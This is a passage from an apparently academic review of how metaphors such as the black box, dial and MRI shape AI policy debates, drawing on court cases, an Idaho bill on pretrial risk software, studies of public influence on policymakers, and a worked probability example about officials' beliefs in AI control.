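| Innovation | Soviet philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines, and researchers turned away from thinking machines | Political campaigns against American science lay behind the rejection |
| Study of effects | The comparison of computer code with legal text drew legal scholars to study code | Software was also becoming more important to the law |
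| Regulatory agenda | Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines | Similar efforts against "killer robots" had less success |
| Policymaking | Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms shaped early debates about nanotechnology | The comparisons may have identified real similarities |
| Legislation and courts | US courts compared search engines to newspaper editorials in censorship cases | Judges may have chosen an analogy to fit their conclusions |

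The court cases are among the best evidence in the review because judges have to publish their reasons. If a ruling depends on a comparison with newspapers, readers can see how. Committees and ministries seldom leave such a clear record. But even a written judgment doesn't show whether the judge would have decided differently if nobody had suggested the comparison.

Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) tested whether public talk about AI sets the political agenda, using statistical models of messages over time to see whether the way the public discussed AI predicted what federal policymakers said next. Public discussion predicted policymakers' later attention to AI in general, but it had no special influence on their attention to ethics, and the public's influence appeared only when people discussed the economic side of AI. Policymakers apparently don't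 just adopt whatever way of talking is popular. The finding concerns broad themes rather than metaphors, and one set of messages can precede another without causing it.

The other study, on childcare policy, is relevant because it tested messages on legislators. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) describe the persuasive effects of stories on state legislators as understudied. That is a reason to be careful about applying experiments on the public to officials, who have staff, party positions and lobbyists to consider as well as the message.

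A case from Idaho shows how hard it is to separate a metaphor from the policy it supports. Jacobson and colleagues studied a 2019 bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. At first, the bill required proof that such tools were free from bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so supporters stressed transparency instead. The bill's Republican sponsor argued that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature then unanimously passed an amended bill.

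The black box image may have helped win support for the bill, which would fit Maas's claim that how a problem is described affects which solutions seem acceptable. But the amendment also removed the requirement to prove that the tools were unbiased, so legislators who had objected to that requirement could now support the bill whatever words its sponsor used. To isolate the effect of the image, researchers would need to have legislators judge the same amended bill, described with and without the image.

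Maas's collection of 55 ways of describing AI includes black boxes, brains, aliens, weapons and electricity, but no knob, dial or switch. This is weak evidence about control metaphors, because he collected descriptions of AI as a whole and not of ways to change it. Maas warns that calling AI a black box can make it seem incomprehensible and impossible to alter, which is the opposite of what a dial suggests. The Federation of American Scientists also calls today's most advanced systems black boxes. Officials who hear both metaphors may expect researchers who look inside these systems to find controls that work like dials.

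Control metaphors could matter most in Maas's last stage. Suppose a company advertises a reliable dial for dangerous advice, and its model then gives such advice to a user who is harmed. The user's lawyer could argue that the company knew how to prevent this and failed to turn the dial. The company would have a strong reason to explain how unreliable steering is. Courts already hear arguments about what AI is like. In copyright suits, artists have called image generators "collage tools" that contain compressed copies of their work, while others compare the generators to an inspector who measures a picture.

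### From control language to belief

American officials use control language. DARPA writes about steering agents and correcting their course, and the Action Plan calls for research on "AI control systems". Much of this vocabulary comes from engineering, where control means keeping a system's behaviour close to a target despite disturbances. The more specific images of precise intervention, such as the surgical tool, come from the advocacy texts rather than from officials.

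It is much harder to infer what officials believe. A call for research describes what its sponsors want, and they may want it precisely because they think it is missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all research officials are overconfident about control. If 90% of the overconfident ones would ask for better steering in a call for proposals, and so would 80% of the others, then the probability that an official who asks for it is overconfident is

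(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The request raises the probability by only 3 points. Suppose the same call also includes a warning that current methods don't scale, and that 60% of overconfident officials would include such a warning, compared with 90% of the others. If the warning and the request are otherwise unrelated, the probability falls to about 43%. The warning is somewhat stronger evidence than the request, but both are weak evidence of what a particular official thinks.

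The warnings count against a simple version of the critics' argument. If control metaphors had convinced the people who wrote these documents that models have working controls, the documents would probably treat control as an existing capability. Instead, the Action Plan emphasises poor understanding, DARPA emphasises control mechanisms that don't scale, and both international assessments question the practical value of interpretability. But anyone asking for research money has a reason to emphasise what is missing, and the international assessments reflect the views of scientists more than those of ministers. Officials who never write about AI could also be more confident about control. Pauwels's review of synthetic biology left the same question about beliefs open.

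The most traceable borrowing in these texts is the MRI, a metaphor for reading models. The Federation's memo takes it from Amodei, along with several arguments, including his estimate of how long reliable interpretability will take. If the memo persuaded an official to hold such a belief, the metaphor might have helped, but so might the estimate or Amodei's position at Anthropic.

DARPA's guide makes it easier to trace how the language develops. Companies took part in the workshop that shaped it, so "steerability" could have come from their staff, from the agencies or from DARPA's own engineers. Workshop records and early drafts might show who introduced the word and whether the requirements changed when it appeared. DARPA also plans to revise the guide every six months, so researchers could compare versions to see whether its steering requirements follow new experimental results or keep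 growing when the results are poor.
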